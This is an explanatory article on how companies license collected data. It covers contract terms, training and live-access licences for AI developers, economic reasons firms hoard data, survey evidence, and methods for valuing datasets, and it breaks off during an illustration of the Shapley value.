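# Markets for licensing the data that companies collect

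## What a data licence is and who takes part in one

A data licence is a contract in which a company that has collected a dataset, the data holder, lets another party use it on stated terms while retaining the dataset. Advertisers, lenders and investors have licensed data for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently joined them because they need large amounts of text, images and records to build their models.

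Economists call data nonrival, meaning that any number of parties can use it at once without using it up. Varian (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, contrasts data with oil, which is gone once someone burns it. Copying a dataset also costs next to nothing. Yet most companies with records that others want license them to nobody, even though it seems they could license them to every willing buyer and lose nothing.

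Ipsos interviewed 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026 for the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026). About 86% of UK businesses handled digitised data. Virtually none of these reported selling any in the previous twelve months, while about 11% had shared data for free and 5% had bought some. The statisticians advise caution about the sales figure because the sample may include few firms whose main trade is data, and firms that sell data as part of something else may not count that as selling it. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, reports higher figures in response to a broader question: 4.35% of enterprises, and 11.29% of those with 250 or more staff, sell their own data or give third parties access to it.

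One reason, according to Belleflamme in *Economic models of data*, is that data has strategic value to the firms that hold it. Many holders are also wary of the newest buyers, who want data to train AI models. In the UK survey, 73% of businesses with digitised data said they would be uncomfortable with outsiders training AI models on it, and 18% said they would be comfortable.

### Licences, sales and services

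As Varian notes, data holders rarely sell data the way people sell private goods; they license it for specific uses. Someone who buys a van may drive it anywhere or resell it, and the seller no longer has it, whereas a data licensee gets only the uses listed in the contract, and the holder keeps the data.

The *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), non-binding model rules from the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, distinguish contracts for the *transfer* of data from contracts for *simple access*. In a transfer, the nearest equivalent to a sale, the recipient gains control of a copy. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the recipient may use that copy for any lawful purpose and supply it to others, and the supplier may also keep a copy and go on supplying it. With simple access, the data stays on the supplier's systems, and the recipient may process it only for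 purposes consistent with the contract. A data licence can take either form, provided that the contract limits what the buyer may do.

The buyer of a service built on data never receives the dataset. A lender that buys a credit score gets one number about an applicant, not the repayment records behind it. A hotel that buys a benchmark report learns how its occupancy compares with the local average, but does not see its neighbours' bookings. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) describes a purer case in search advertising. A search engine could tell advertisers who is searching for what, but it earns more by selling slots beside the results, so advertisers benefit from the data without receiving any of it. Companies probably earn a good deal of their data revenue from services, which a count of data licences would miss.

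A copyright licence for a single work, such as a novelist's permission to film a book, also differs from a data licence, because copyright covers what an author has created and not bare facts. *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data* (Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer, 2017) distinguishes books, music and news articles, which copyright protects, from the underlying data, which it does not. In the United States even a telephone directory falls outside copyright. Companies still license such material. Varian gives the example of firms that merge census figures with geographic data and license the result, often with a ban on resale, which courts will enforce as they would any other private contract. When a dataset consists of works, as a news archive does, one contract has to serve as both a copyright licence and a data licence.

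### The parties, and where the data comes from

Much of this data is by-product data, which a company collects while doing other business. Varian mentions a chain of restaurants whose everyday records could help managers see why some branches do better than others. Other companies make data for sale by recording speech, labelling images or paying specialists to write answers. Some cases fall between the two. To collect the speech it needed for voice recognition, Google once offered a telephone directory that people could search by voice.

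A company that holds data as a by-product has already paid to collect it and can copy a finished dataset cheaply, but getting the data into a finished state may be expensive. The company collected the data for its own purposes, on its own systems, and often without thinking to ask customers whether anyone else might use it. Varian notes that connecting a business's idiosyncratic old systems is often the most expensive part of building a usable data supply. A company that makes data for sale can settle the format and the permissions before it starts.

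Besides the holder and the buyer, two other parties often take part. Data subjects are the people whom the data describes or who wrote it, such as customers, users and employees. They seldom sign the licence. A broker finds and prepares other companies' data, then resells or sublicenses it. Equifax's Work Number, a product that Bergemann and Bonatti discuss, involves all four. The data subjects are employees, and the holders are payroll services that keep their records. Equifax, a credit agency, acts as the broker. It gets the records from the payroll services and sells confirmation of a person's job and income to buyers such as lenders and prospective employers.

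### The terms, in one example

A hypothetical parcel company has ten years of delivery records, which show each parcel's address, the time of every delivery attempt, the van's route and whether anyone came to the door. A software company wants to use the records to build a model that predicts when a parcel will arrive, and then sell the model to online shops.

The scope of use, which lists what the buyer may do with the data, is likely to take longest to settle. IAB's *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), guidance from an advertising trade body, advises data holders to define it narrowly and precisely. The parcel company would let the buyer train the prediction model and perhaps do nothing else, which would rule out mailing lists and tables of which streets order most. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022), the standard terms of a Seattle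 company that supplies data for speech, language and image models, lets customers use the data inside their own business and sell models they have trained on it. They may not sell the data, and the models must not produce recognisable content from contributors, such as a person's voice. Older contracts can be less clear about scope, since the people who drafted them may not have had AI in mind. Practical Law's *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (2024) advises companies that hold data under such licences to check their scope before training on it.

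Data licences vary in duration. Microsoft hosts a template agreement for training data with a default term of one year. Defined.ai sets no end date, and either side may leave on sixty days' notice.

Under an exclusive licence, the parcel company may not license the same records to the software company's competitors. Firms tend to pay much more for data that their competitors cannot get, according to Belleflamme, but a holder that grants an exclusive licence gives up the chance to be paid many times for one dataset. Exclusivity is also hard to enforce. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp point out in *Data Sales and Data Dilution* that a seller could rename a dataset, combine its columns or add a little noise, and then sell essentially the same information again.

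The parcel company's ten years of records won't cover housing estates built later, so the buyer will want to know whether the licence includes updates. A one-time fee suits a single delivery of data, while a subscription suits a monthly feed. Liu and colleagues examined over 3,600 data products on Datarade, an online marketplace, and found that about 46% were available for a one-time fee and over 90% for a subscription or a usage-based price. Many sellers offered both. The parcel company could instead take a share of what the model earns. Neither side would then have to guess the data's value in advance, but they would have to agree on how to calculate the share, and the parcel company would want the right to inspect the buyer's accounts.

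Most data contracts forbid resale, as Liu and colleagues note. The software company's copy of the parcel records is as good as the original, so without a ban the company could immediately become a second supplier.

When the licence ends, the buyer normally has to delete the data. Defined.ai requires its customers to delete, destroy or return every copy and to certify in writing that they have done so. The two law institutes would let a recipient who must return data erase it instead if the other side still has a copy, which seems sensible because the holder never gave the data up.

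Warranties and representations are promises that a party makes about itself and the data. Reed Smith's *The key features of AI licensing* describes representations as legally binding assurances that certain facts are true. The software company would like assurances that the delivery times are accurate and that the parcel company had the right to share its customers' addresses, but it may get less. Defined.ai, for example, supplies data "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is accurate or complete. It agrees to defend customers if a third party alleges that their permitted use infringes US intellectual property or data protection rights, but it caps its total liability at what the customer has paid. The law institutes propose a default that is more generous to the buyer. Data would have to match the supplier's description and samples, and suit the buyer's purpose if the supplier knew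 of that purpose and knew that the buyer was relying on its judgement. A company that holds data as a by-product of its business might hesitate to promise so much. The parcel company, for instance, may not know whether drivers sometimes marked parcels as delivered before reaching the door.

### Training licences and live-access licences

Two kinds of permission have become common in contracts with AI developers. A training licence lets the buyer use data to train a model. A live-access licence lets an AI product fetch and show current content when it answers a user, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

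A model of the kind behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for calculating an output from an input. The numbers start out more or less random, so the output does too. In training, a program has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The parcel model would learn in the same way, with arrival times in place of words. After training, the developer can delete the dataset and the model will still work, because it needs only the numbers and the recipe.

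For the same reason, the buyer cannot simply return the data. The software company can erase its copy of the delivery records, but training on each record adjusted the same set of numbers, so no separate part of the model holds the parcel company's contribution. The IAB's lawyers consider it impossible to remove what a model has learned without destroying the model. The developer could also train a new model without the data, but would then pay for training twice. Under the template that Microsoft hosts, the user deletes the training data when the agreement ends and publishes the trained model under an open-source licence, so the model is meant to remain available after the permission to use the data ends.

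The holder has more control with live access. Suppose an AI shopping assistant queries the parcel company's systems whenever a user asks where an order is. The company can stop supplying delivery data by switching off the connection, although the IAB warns that a licensee may not be able to delete everything it has already collected. One-time fees suit training, while periodic or per-request fees suit live access. A holder can also allow one use without the other, for instance by letting an AI product summarise its current pages but not train on them.

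### Some hard cases

Reddit, a discussion site, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), *The Economics of AI Training Data*. Reddit can be the holder of posts that other people wrote because, on the definition used here, the holder is whoever collected the data and can let others use it. Duch-Brown and colleagues observe that legal ownership of data is only weakly defined and that control in practice largely takes its place. The users are data subjects, because they wrote the posts. They probably also have copyright in many of the posts, so Reddit needs their permission to pass the posts on, which it gets through its terms of service. The data licence therefore depends on a great many small copyright licences. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, 17 pay only the intermediary between the people who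 created the data and the buyer.

A supermarket that "sells" its till records keeps a copy, which it needs to reorder stock. Whether it has granted a licence depends on the contract. If a research firm may use the records only to measure market shares and may not pass them on, the deal is a licence. If the contract sets no limits, the firm may do anything lawful with its copy under the law institutes' default terms, and the deal is close to an outright sale. If the supermarket only sends a soup maker a monthly report on soup, it has sold a service. The data has data subjects if purchases are tied to a loyalty card, because they then describe a household, but not if it only counts the tins sold in each shop.

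A deal for a bankrupt firm's email archive fits the definition of a licence worst. If the liquidator sells the only copy and the firm is then dissolved, no holder remains to keep the data, and the deal is a sale. The liquidator could instead license the archive to several AI developers before winding up the firm, or grant one of them an exclusive licence with no end date, which is almost a sale. Either way, a dissolved firm cannot audit anyone, insist on deletion or pay out on a warranty, so the buyer bears the risk of claims from the employees and correspondents whose messages it now has. Reed Smith reports that uncertainty about data rights has changed the price of some company acquisitions and prevented others from closing. The buyer may also be bound by the firm's old promises. Under the law institutes' principles, a recipient that knew of the supplier's obligations to third parties when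 it signed may not use the data in a way that breaks them, and a promise to keep customers' emails private seems to be such an obligation.

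## Why a company may refuse to license data it could share at almost no cost

A company that licenses its data may lose customers because of what the buyer does with it, and the buyer with the most to gain may be a competitor. Even when the buyer is harmless, the fee may look too small to be worth the trouble. A bankrupt firm has no customers left to lose, so its liquidator can license its data to whoever will pay.

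### Why wide use is valuable

Data is nonrival, but it is also highly excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. A company can encrypt its data and monitor who opens it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts data with ideas, which are also nonrival but spread when engineers change jobs. Every maker of self-driving cars knows how machine learning works, but each keeps its driving data to itself.

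The two economists compare wide use of data to a world in which every car worker could use the whole industry's machinery at once. They also give the example of software that learns to recognise skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital trains the software only on its own patients' images, doctors get a worse tool than they would if it were trained on images from the whole country. Hospitals could pool their images without losing any of them.

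Jones and Tonetti used published image-recognition experiments to make five estimates of how errors fall as the number of training images grows. At the average estimate, doubling the images cuts the error rate by 5% to 6%. If the same rate held for medical images, a thousand equal-sized hospitals that pooled their images would cut their errors by more than 40%, because each would have a thousand times as many images, or about ten doublings.

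### Jones and Tonetti's model of hoarding

Jones and Tonetti (2020) argue that companies may hoard data because they fear that new firms will displace them, which economists call creative destruction.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each firm makes its own variety of a product, such as one make of self-driving car. Every unit customers use yields one unit of data, and data from any make can improve all of them. A firm may sell some of its data to an intermediary, which bundles it with other firms' data and resells it. The more data a firm sells, the greater the risk that another firm will take over its market. Jones and Tonetti set this risk so that a firm selling all its data could expect to survive for about five years.

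A firm sells data until the income from selling a little more no longer makes up for the added risk of failure. If the firm fails, its shareholders' loss is not a loss to society, because another firm takes over the product and the knowledge of how to make it survives. Jones and Tonetti explain in *Consumers should own their data* that firms therefore sell less data than would be best for everyone.

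If customers owned the data, a Tesla driver would have no stake in whether Tesla or its competitor Waymo wins, and would sell to both, holding back data only to protect their privacy. Jones and Tonetti compared ownership by companies and ownership by customers with a legal ban on sharing and with the best possible arrangement. They measured the loss in each case as the cut in everyone's consumption that would do equal harm.

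| Arrangement | Share of a firm's data that other firms can use | Loss compared with the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 66% | none |
| Customers own the data | 59% | about 1% |
| Firms own the data | 16% | about 11% |
| Law bans sharing | 0% | about 66% |

The ban has the worst outcome in the model, even though the model assumes that the loss of privacy from sharing all of a person's data with every firm does as much harm as a 10% cut in consumption. Tonetti told the American Economic Association (2020) that such a law would protect privacy "in a really costly way".

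Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for a real economy, and the sizes are sensitive to the details of the model. In the 2019 version, with the same parameter values, the loss was about 7.5% when firms owned the data and about 60% under a ban, though the ranking stayed the same. Customer ownership did better than firm ownership in most of the cases they tried. Firm ownership did slightly better only when the threat of displacement was weak.

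The case for customer ownership depends on the assumption that consumers cannot credibly promise a company that they will sell their data to nobody else, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. If drivers could make that promise, Tesla could pay them for it, and the data would be as closely held as before. In practice, a carmaker might put the promise in the terms of sale, and most drivers would probably accept it. The model also leaves out the cost of dealing with millions of individual sellers.

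*Is data nonrivalrous*, a critique from the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah, argues that the two economists' conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definitions matter to a company deciding whether to license its data. Any number of carriers could share the parcel company's delivery records without using them up, but once they all had the records, none would gain an advantage from them.

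### The refusal in numbers

Suppose the delivery records let the parcel company plan better routes than its only rival, and it earns 100 a year while the rival earns 20. If it licenses the records, both companies plan equally good routes and cut prices to win each other's customers, and each earns 50. The rival would pay at most the 30 it gains, but the parcel company would need at least 50 to make up for its loss, so they make no deal.

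Suppose also that the lower prices and better service would be worth 60 a year to customers. The two companies together would earn 20 less, so the licence would produce a net gain of 40. In principle, customers could cover the companies' loss and still be better off. But thousands of households that would each save a few pounds have no practical way to pool their money and pay a company to license its data to a rival.

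The result changes if the buyer does not compete with the holder. A software company could raise its profit by 30 a year by using the records to predict arrival times for online shops. The parcel company would still earn 100. If preparing the records costs the parcel company 10 a year, any annual fee between 10 and 30 leaves both better off.

It is harder to predict whether an AI developer would compete with the parcel company. The developer too would gain 30 from the records, but it might later use what its model has learned to run its own delivery service, which would cut the parcel company's profit from 100 to 50. Even for a fee of 30, the most the developer would pay, the parcel company should refuse if it thinks the chance of this is above 60%. If the 30 is a single payment and the new service would reduce profit by 50 a year for five years, the threshold drops to 12%, because a 12%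 chance of losing 250 is an expected loss of 30. The two would then fail to agree if the parcel company put the chance at 20%, even if the developer sincerely believed that it would never deliver parcels. A contract clause against competing uses would reduce this disagreement only to the extent that the parcel company could detect a breach.

Refusing protects the parcel company only if the developer cannot get similar records elsewhere. If another carrier licenses comparable records, the parcel company faces the new competitor anyway and earns no licensing fee. Companies with similar data may therefore each have a reason to license before the others do, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

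Several recent papers model the same conflict more generally. According to *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026), the largest technical gains come from exchange between close competitors, because they serve similar customers and need to predict the same things. But customers compare firms, so a firm may improve and still lose market share if its competitor improves more. In *Data as Commodity* (2025), trades that benefit both buyer and seller in a market with many firms are not worthwhile in a market with few, where the two compete more directly.

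Sharing with a rival can still be profitable. Chen and Keppo (2025), as summarised in *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025), found that firms are more likely to share when their data is complementary or the market is very uncertain, because the whole market may grow enough to outweigh the lost advantage. A contract might also compensate the firm that loses by sharing. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes one that removes the effect on market shares and gives firms no reason to misreport how much data they have. It works best for firms with similar amounts of data. A dominant firm gains little from more use of its own data, and its smaller rivals never receive enough to catch up. The contract also does not cover competition for future customers, which is probably a market leader's main worry.

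### How each further sale dilutes the last

A company that doesn't compete with its buyers may still have trouble licensing its data if the buyers compete with one another. Liu and colleagues' *Data Sales and Data Dilution* models data that lowers a firm's production costs but raises its profits only when the competitor it faces does not have the same data. Each further sale therefore makes the data less valuable to every earlier buyer.

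Suppose 100 firms compete, and a dataset's annual value to each firm that has it is 100 minus the number of firms that have it. The data is worth 99 a year if only one firm has it and nothing if all 100 do. The seller earns the most, 2,500 a year, by licensing the data to 50 firms at 50 each.

If those 50 buyers have paid in advance for permanent copies, though, the seller already has their money and can earn more by selling further copies. It might sell 25 more, which would reduce the value of every copy from 50 to 25 a year, at no cost to the seller. Buyers who expect this will pay less at the start.

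How much less the seller earns depends on how heavily the two sides discount the future. If both treat a payment next year as worth 90% of one today, the formulas in the paper imply that the seller reaches about a quarter of the market in the first year and more than half by the third. Although the seller has no competitors, its own later sales hold down its price, and the first buyers pay about a third of what they would pay if they knew that sales would stop with them. Over the whole period, the seller earns less than half of what it could have earned by credibly limiting its sales to half the market.

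A contract limiting the number of copies would not easily solve this, because the seller can disguise a dataset and sell it again. Liu and colleagues add that when the same breach affects many buyers, each may wait for another to pay for the lawsuit.

Subscriptions help because buyers pay again each year and can see how many others are subscribing. If the seller takes on too many, everyone will pay less, so it has a reason to stop at the profitable number. But a subscription service costs money to set up and brings in revenue slowly. A seller may prefer to sell permanent copies if it needs cash now, has few potential buyers, or has data that goes out of date quickly.

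Liu and colleagues checked these predictions against listings on the Datarade marketplace. The published version of their study (2025) covers 3,206 products from 445 providers, fewer than the earlier draft, and its percentages also differ. Buyers could pay a one-time fee for 64% of products and a monthly or yearly fee for 81%, with about half offering both options. The researchers matched providers to records of their age and venture funding, and estimated the market for each product by comparing its description with the annual reports of American companies.

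Providers that had raised more money were less likely to sell outright. Those with two funding rounds were 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer a one-time purchase than those with one, and 3.7 points more likely to offer a licence. Products of interest to more competing buyers were also more likely to come with a licence. To study ageing data, the researchers left out products updated at least daily, since buyers would want a subscription to those anyway. Among the remaining 709 products, those serving the fastest-changing industries were 17 points more likely to come with a one-time purchase.

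Liu and colleagues also predicted that data sellers would grow more slowly than other technology companies, because each new customer makes the product worth less to the rest. The average start-up in their sample increased in value by a factor of about six between funding rounds, and data sellers increased much less. But many other things could hold back a data company, and the researchers describe all these results as correlations. Every firm in the sample had also chosen to sell, and many sold lists of companies and business contacts. The study therefore cannot show how many companies stay out of the market because of dilution, though it does suggest why those that enter may find prices disappointing.

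Dilution matters most when buyers compete by acting on the same information, as traders do. It does not affect all data. Liu and colleagues point out that a weather forecast is just as useful to someone with an umbrella after other people have read it. When a company relies on its own by-product data, dilution first reduces the data's value to the company itself.

### Costs and incentives inside the company

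A company may refuse for reasons that have little to do with competitors, such as the staff time that licensing would take. A company with £500 million in annual sales that could license its records for £200,000 a year would increase its revenue by 0.04%. This would require engineers to extract the records from old systems and clean them, lawyers to read years of customer contracts, and someone to answer the buyer's questions. The same people could probably earn the company more by working on its main product.

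It may also be unclear who should decide. The operations department collects the delivery records, the IT department stores them, and the legal department has to approve any release. Whoever pushes the licence through will get little credit for earning £200,000, and a lot of blame if a newspaper reports that the company is selling its customers' addresses. Refusing is therefore safer for each person involved, even if the licence would be profitable for the company.

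Surveys give some idea of how much these reasons matter, and the most detailed ones come from Germany. *Data Sharing in Germany*, by the Bavarian research institute bidt, found that 21% of 1,051 industrial and related service companies provided data to others, while 38% received some. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, reports that 41% of 605 companies used data marketplaces to get data and 16% used them to provide it.

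Most companies that do not share data do not expect to start soon. *Data Sharing*, a January 2023 survey of about 1,400 firms by the economic research institute ZEW, asked how likely they were to begin or expand sharing within two years. Firms that did not yet share put the chance at 8% on average, and about 70% ruled it out. Firms that already shared put the chance of sharing more at an average of 55% in the information economy and 41% in manufacturing. Part of that gap may come from the cost of getting started, since a company that has already licensed one dataset has people who know how to do it. Larger firms and those that stored more kinds of data digitally were also more open to sharing.

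Valve World Expo's *Data is hardly used by German companies*, a trade-fair news report, gives the reasons that companies named for not offering data. They could name several:

- 58% said that data protection rules did not allow it.
- 44% were unsure whether it was legal.
- 41% worried that others might use the data against their will.
- 33% said that their data was not compatible.
- 21% feared giving away trade secrets.

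Legal worries rank first, but the answers may overstate them. A manager can easily say "Data protection does not allow it" without having checked, and it sounds better than admitting that nobody has looked into it. Fear of competitors is not a separate category here and is probably spread across the answers about unwanted uses and trade secrets. The figures reflect German conditions, including strict attitudes to privacy, and firms elsewhere might answer differently.

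Cost and lack of skills seem to matter as well. In the Bitkom survey, 60% of companies made little or no use of their own data. Preparing data for someone else is expensive for a company that has never got it into good enough shape for its own use. In DIHK's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), a survey by the German chambers of commerce, about half of the firms named technical problems as an obstacle to using data, and more than a third lacked the know-how. That question did not cover licensing.

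ZEW found that firms were more inclined to share data if they were paid, had a secure legal framework, or got access to other firms' data in return. But many firms were unsure what they would gain, and an uncertain fee is a weak incentive. So many firms rule out sharing altogether that most seem never to compare a competitor's offer with a harmless buyer's. Concern about competitors may matter more among the minority that do consider individual buyers, and those firms may well hold the most valuable data.

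### When refusal may be efficient

Once a dataset exists, any fee above the small cost of copying it may exclude someone who could have used it. But someone has to collect the data first, and nobody would be paid for doing so if everyone could have it for free.

Suppose that before anyone had delivery records, the two carriers earned 40 a year each, and that collecting the records costs 45 a year in scanners and staff. With exclusive use, the parcel company earns 100 less the 45, or 55. That is more than 40, so it collects them. If a law made it share the records with its rival for free, it would earn 50 less 45, or 5, and would not collect them. Even with a fee of 30, the most the rival would pay, it would earn only 35, which is still less than 40. Customers would not get the benefit worth 60, because the records would not exist.

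Jones and Tonetti's numerical results cannot capture the loss from a weaker incentive to collect data, because in their model data appears automatically whenever someone uses a product. But in a 2020 presentation of their paper, they list this weaker incentive among the costs of forced sharing, and suggest that any requirement to share might target particular cases, such as safety data after an aircraft crash. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* also summarises a study by Krämer and Shekhar (2025), which found that sharing could encourage innovation by increasing competition, but could also weaken established firms' incentive to innovate once they lose exclusivity.

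Liu and colleagues similarly find that, under the same 90% discounting, a seller that offers subscriptions improves its data about twice as much as one that sells permanent copies, because it expects to keep more of the revenue. Better data makes other firms more efficient and their products cheaper, so consumers often do better when the seller has some market power. When products are close substitutes, though, selling permanent copies usually serves consumers better.

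The argument is much weaker for by-product data. If the parcel company has to scan every parcel anyway to run its business, the records cost it nothing extra to collect. Even if it had to share them for free, it would earn 50 with them and 40 without them, so it would keep scanning. Most real cases probably fall in between. Tesla's cars need cameras to drive, for example, but sending back and storing the recordings costs money, which the company might not spend if its competitors got them too.

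The need to reward data collection also does not justify turning away a buyer that poses no competitive threat. The software company's fee would increase the parcel company's return on its records, giving it more reason to collect them. Refusing makes sense only if preparing the data and the legal risk would cost more than the 30 a year the software company is willing to pay.

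## What a dataset is worth and how a buyer can judge it before paying

In the examples so far, the software company knew that the delivery records would earn it 30 a year, but a real buyer would have to guess. It cannot judge the records without seeing them, and once it has seen them all, it has little reason to pay.

### Arrow's paradox and the market for lemons

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of this problem, the information paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers do not know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Arrow was writing mainly about inventions, but he also mentioned what businesses learn about their markets through ordinary work, which is close to by-product data. The paradox would disappear if sellers could fully control what buyers did with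 information, because buyers could then look first and still have to pay to use it. Arrow thought no law could give sellers such control, since anyone who uses information productively reveals at least part of it.

The paradox is worse for data than for most other information. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer who inspects a whole dataset can keep a perfect copy, whereas someone who sees an invention may still struggle to reproduce it.

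Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information before paying may judge it by the average value of information of that kind. This can drive away sellers of the best data. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in 1970 about markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to data.

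Suppose ten companies offer datasets that look alike. Five are worth 100 to a buyer and five are worth 20, so a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 60. If cleaning each good dataset and clearing it with lawyers costs 70, the good sellers withdraw. Buyers realise that only the poor datasets remain and offer 20. Selling each good dataset would have produced a gain of 30, but none is sold. *Conditional Recall* (2025) connects this to Arrow's paradox, since a seller can get more than the average price only by showing the information, which gives it away.

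Data holders often know much less about what they are selling than used-car dealers, who usually know which of their cars are bad. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) found that sellers in China's data market often had no idea what a dataset was worth to a particular buyer. The parcel company, for example, knows how it recorded its deliveries but not whether the records would improve someone else's predictions, so it could not settle a buyer's doubts even if it were honest. The finding draws on fieldwork between 2022 and 2025, which included four months inside a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange, legal work for two AI start-ups and more than 30 interviews.

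A buyer cannot detect some faults by inspecting the data. A delivery time of 14:05 looks the same whether the driver entered it at the door or an hour later in a lay-by.

### Samples and trials

The cheapest remedy is a free sample. The software company could ask for 1,000 delivery records and check the format, the missing fields and the spread of dates, but it would learn little about rare events. If one delivery in 10,000 takes place during a flood, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Zhang and Zhu saw the same difficulty in medical imaging, where buyers asked hospitals for extracts but could not tell from them how many rare diseases the full collection covered. A seller may also pick its best records for the sample.

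Even sellers with good data do not always want to give free samples. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity and several sellers whose data may be precise or noisy. Each seller commits to a number of free records before knowing how well its data will suit the buyer. The buyer then uses the free records to judge how noisy each seller's data is, and buys from the seller with the best combination of quality and cost.

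In a model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, sellers can offer buyers free sample records. Under some conditions, no seller offers any. A sample may reveal that a seller's data is poor. It can also cost a seller with good data money, because a buyer needs fewer precise records than noisy ones. If the data looks half as noisy, the buyer orders half as many records. With enough sellers, however, all of them give away as much as the rules allow, because a seller who holds back will almost certainly lose to a rival whose data looks better. The model assumes that sellers cannot pick their best records and that buyers use the samples only for evaluation. A company with unusual by-product data has few direct rivals, so it probably faces little of this pressure.

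A trial inside the seller's systems lets the buyer test the whole dataset and take away only the results. The same arrangement can replace delivery altogether. It avoids the problem of rare events, but the buyer has to show the seller its model or at least its task, and the seller has to build a secure environment for a customer who may not buy. A developer of large models would probably test the data on a small model first, and the gain may not carry over to a large one. Sometimes the trial results are all the buyer needs. For example, a trader who learns from a trial that a retailer's sales have fallen may not need the sales records.

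*Conditional Recall* traces the paradox to buyers' inability to forget what they have seen. A program can inspect a dataset, report its assessment, and then have its memory of the contents erased. But both sides would have to trust the program, and its assessment would be only as reliable as the test it used.

Many of the Chinese buyers bought a small batch first, tested it and then ordered more. This works best when later batches resemble the first. But the first batch may provide most of the benefit, so even a satisfied buyer may need little more data.

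### Quality reports and reputation

Sellers can use a datasheet to explain how they collected their data and what it contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a datasheet is worthless as a signal if any seller can write one at the same cost. It becomes informative when a false statement carries a penalty. A warranty creates such a penalty, but companies that collect data as a by-product of their business are often reluctant to give one.

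The parcel company could instead pay an independent auditor to certify its data by checking the records against a few hundred deliveries that the auditor had watched. The certificate would help every buyer who cares about delivery times, but not buyers who need parcel weights. The company would also have to pay for the audit before it knew whether anyone wanted the data.

Buyers therefore often judge the seller, or as Zhang and Zhu put it, they "price the dataset by pricing the seller". Buyers of medical images used a hospital's official rank as a guide, because they expected leading hospitals to have better scanners, more complete records and more patients with unusual conditions. They commonly spent a long time trying to persuade a department head at a top hospital, and started again at another if that failed. They preferred this to collecting images from many lower-ranked hospitals.

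Hospital rank is probably some guide to the images, but a buyer who relies on it is still judging by an average, as Arrow described, in this case the average for similar hospitals. A district hospital with unusually careful records will be paid the same as other district hospitals. A company that has never licensed data may have no relevant reputation at all. A parcel company's customers, for example, may trust its deliveries but know nothing about its databases.

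### Payment by result

If neither the buyer nor the seller knows what the data is worth, they can agree to measure its value and base the price on that. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) proposes an automated market that works this way. In its example, shops offer minute-by-minute counts of visitors, and a logistics company wants to forecast demand. The company doesn't know what any one shop's counts are worth, but it knows how much bad forecasts cost. It submits its past demand figures and a bid, such as $1,000 for each percentage point of extra accuracy.

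The marketplace trains a forecasting model on the shops' data, charges the company according to how much the data improves the forecast, and divides the money among the shops. If the company bids less than the going price, the marketplace adds noise to the data, which makes the forecast worse. The payment formula makes it best for the company to bid what accuracy is worth to it. The company receives only forecasts, so it cannot copy the shops' counts.

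Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for the value a dataset loses to each buyer when competitors also buy it. Their design also needs a marketplace that both sides trust to train the model and measure the gain. AI developers generally train their own models, so a data holder would have to rely on the developer's figures. The developer would pay less if it reported a smaller improvement.

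Sellers who grade their own data may exaggerate its quality. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction in which each seller names a price and a level of quality, and the buyer checks the winner's claim against the data it delivers. The stronger the check, the less sellers gain by exaggerating. The method suits faults that the buyer can measure in the delivered data, such as noise, but it would not catch drivers who consistently recorded the wrong time.

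### Why the same dataset is worth more to one buyer than to another

Even a buyer who could inspect a dataset freely would not find a single true value, because the value depends partly on the buyer. Agarwal and colleagues note that a 10% gain in accuracy means something quite different to a hedge fund and to a logistics company. Buyers also differ in their ability to use data. Zhang and Zhu list engineers, computing power and a route to customers among the things a buyer needs to turn a dataset into revenue.

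A dataset's value may depend most on what data the buyer already has. An imaging start-up with few scans gains a lot from 10,000 routine ones, while a large company with millions gains almost nothing unless the new scans show something its own don't. Economists call the value that a dataset adds to a buyer's existing data its marginal value.

Suppose buyers measure a model's performance in points. Dataset A alone improves the model by 10 points, and so does dataset B. They contain nearly the same information, so together they improve it by only 11. A is therefore worth 10 points to a buyer with no data but only 1 point to a buyer who already has B. Dataset C covers something else, so it adds 6 points regardless of which of the others the buyer has.

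Suppose that each point is worth 1 unit of money, that different companies hold A and B, and that the buyer has neither. If one holder asks for more than 1 while the other asks for 1, the buyer will take only the cheaper dataset and give up the last point. Each holder therefore ends up with 1, and the pair receive 2 for data that improves the model by 11 points. A broker with the rights to both datasets could charge up to 11. This is one reason holders of similar data may do better by pooling it.

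### The Shapley value

Dividing the proceeds from datasets that someone has already used together is a different problem. The buyer with A, B and C gained 17 points. Crediting each dataset with the points lost by removing it would account for only 8 of them, because removing A loses 1 point, removing B loses 1 and removing C loses 6. Agarwal and colleagues show that two identical datasets would each get zero under this method, because the buyer could drop either one without loss.

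The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the gains of any joint effort. Applied to datasets, it credits each one with the value it adds to those that arrived before it, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 1 | 6 |
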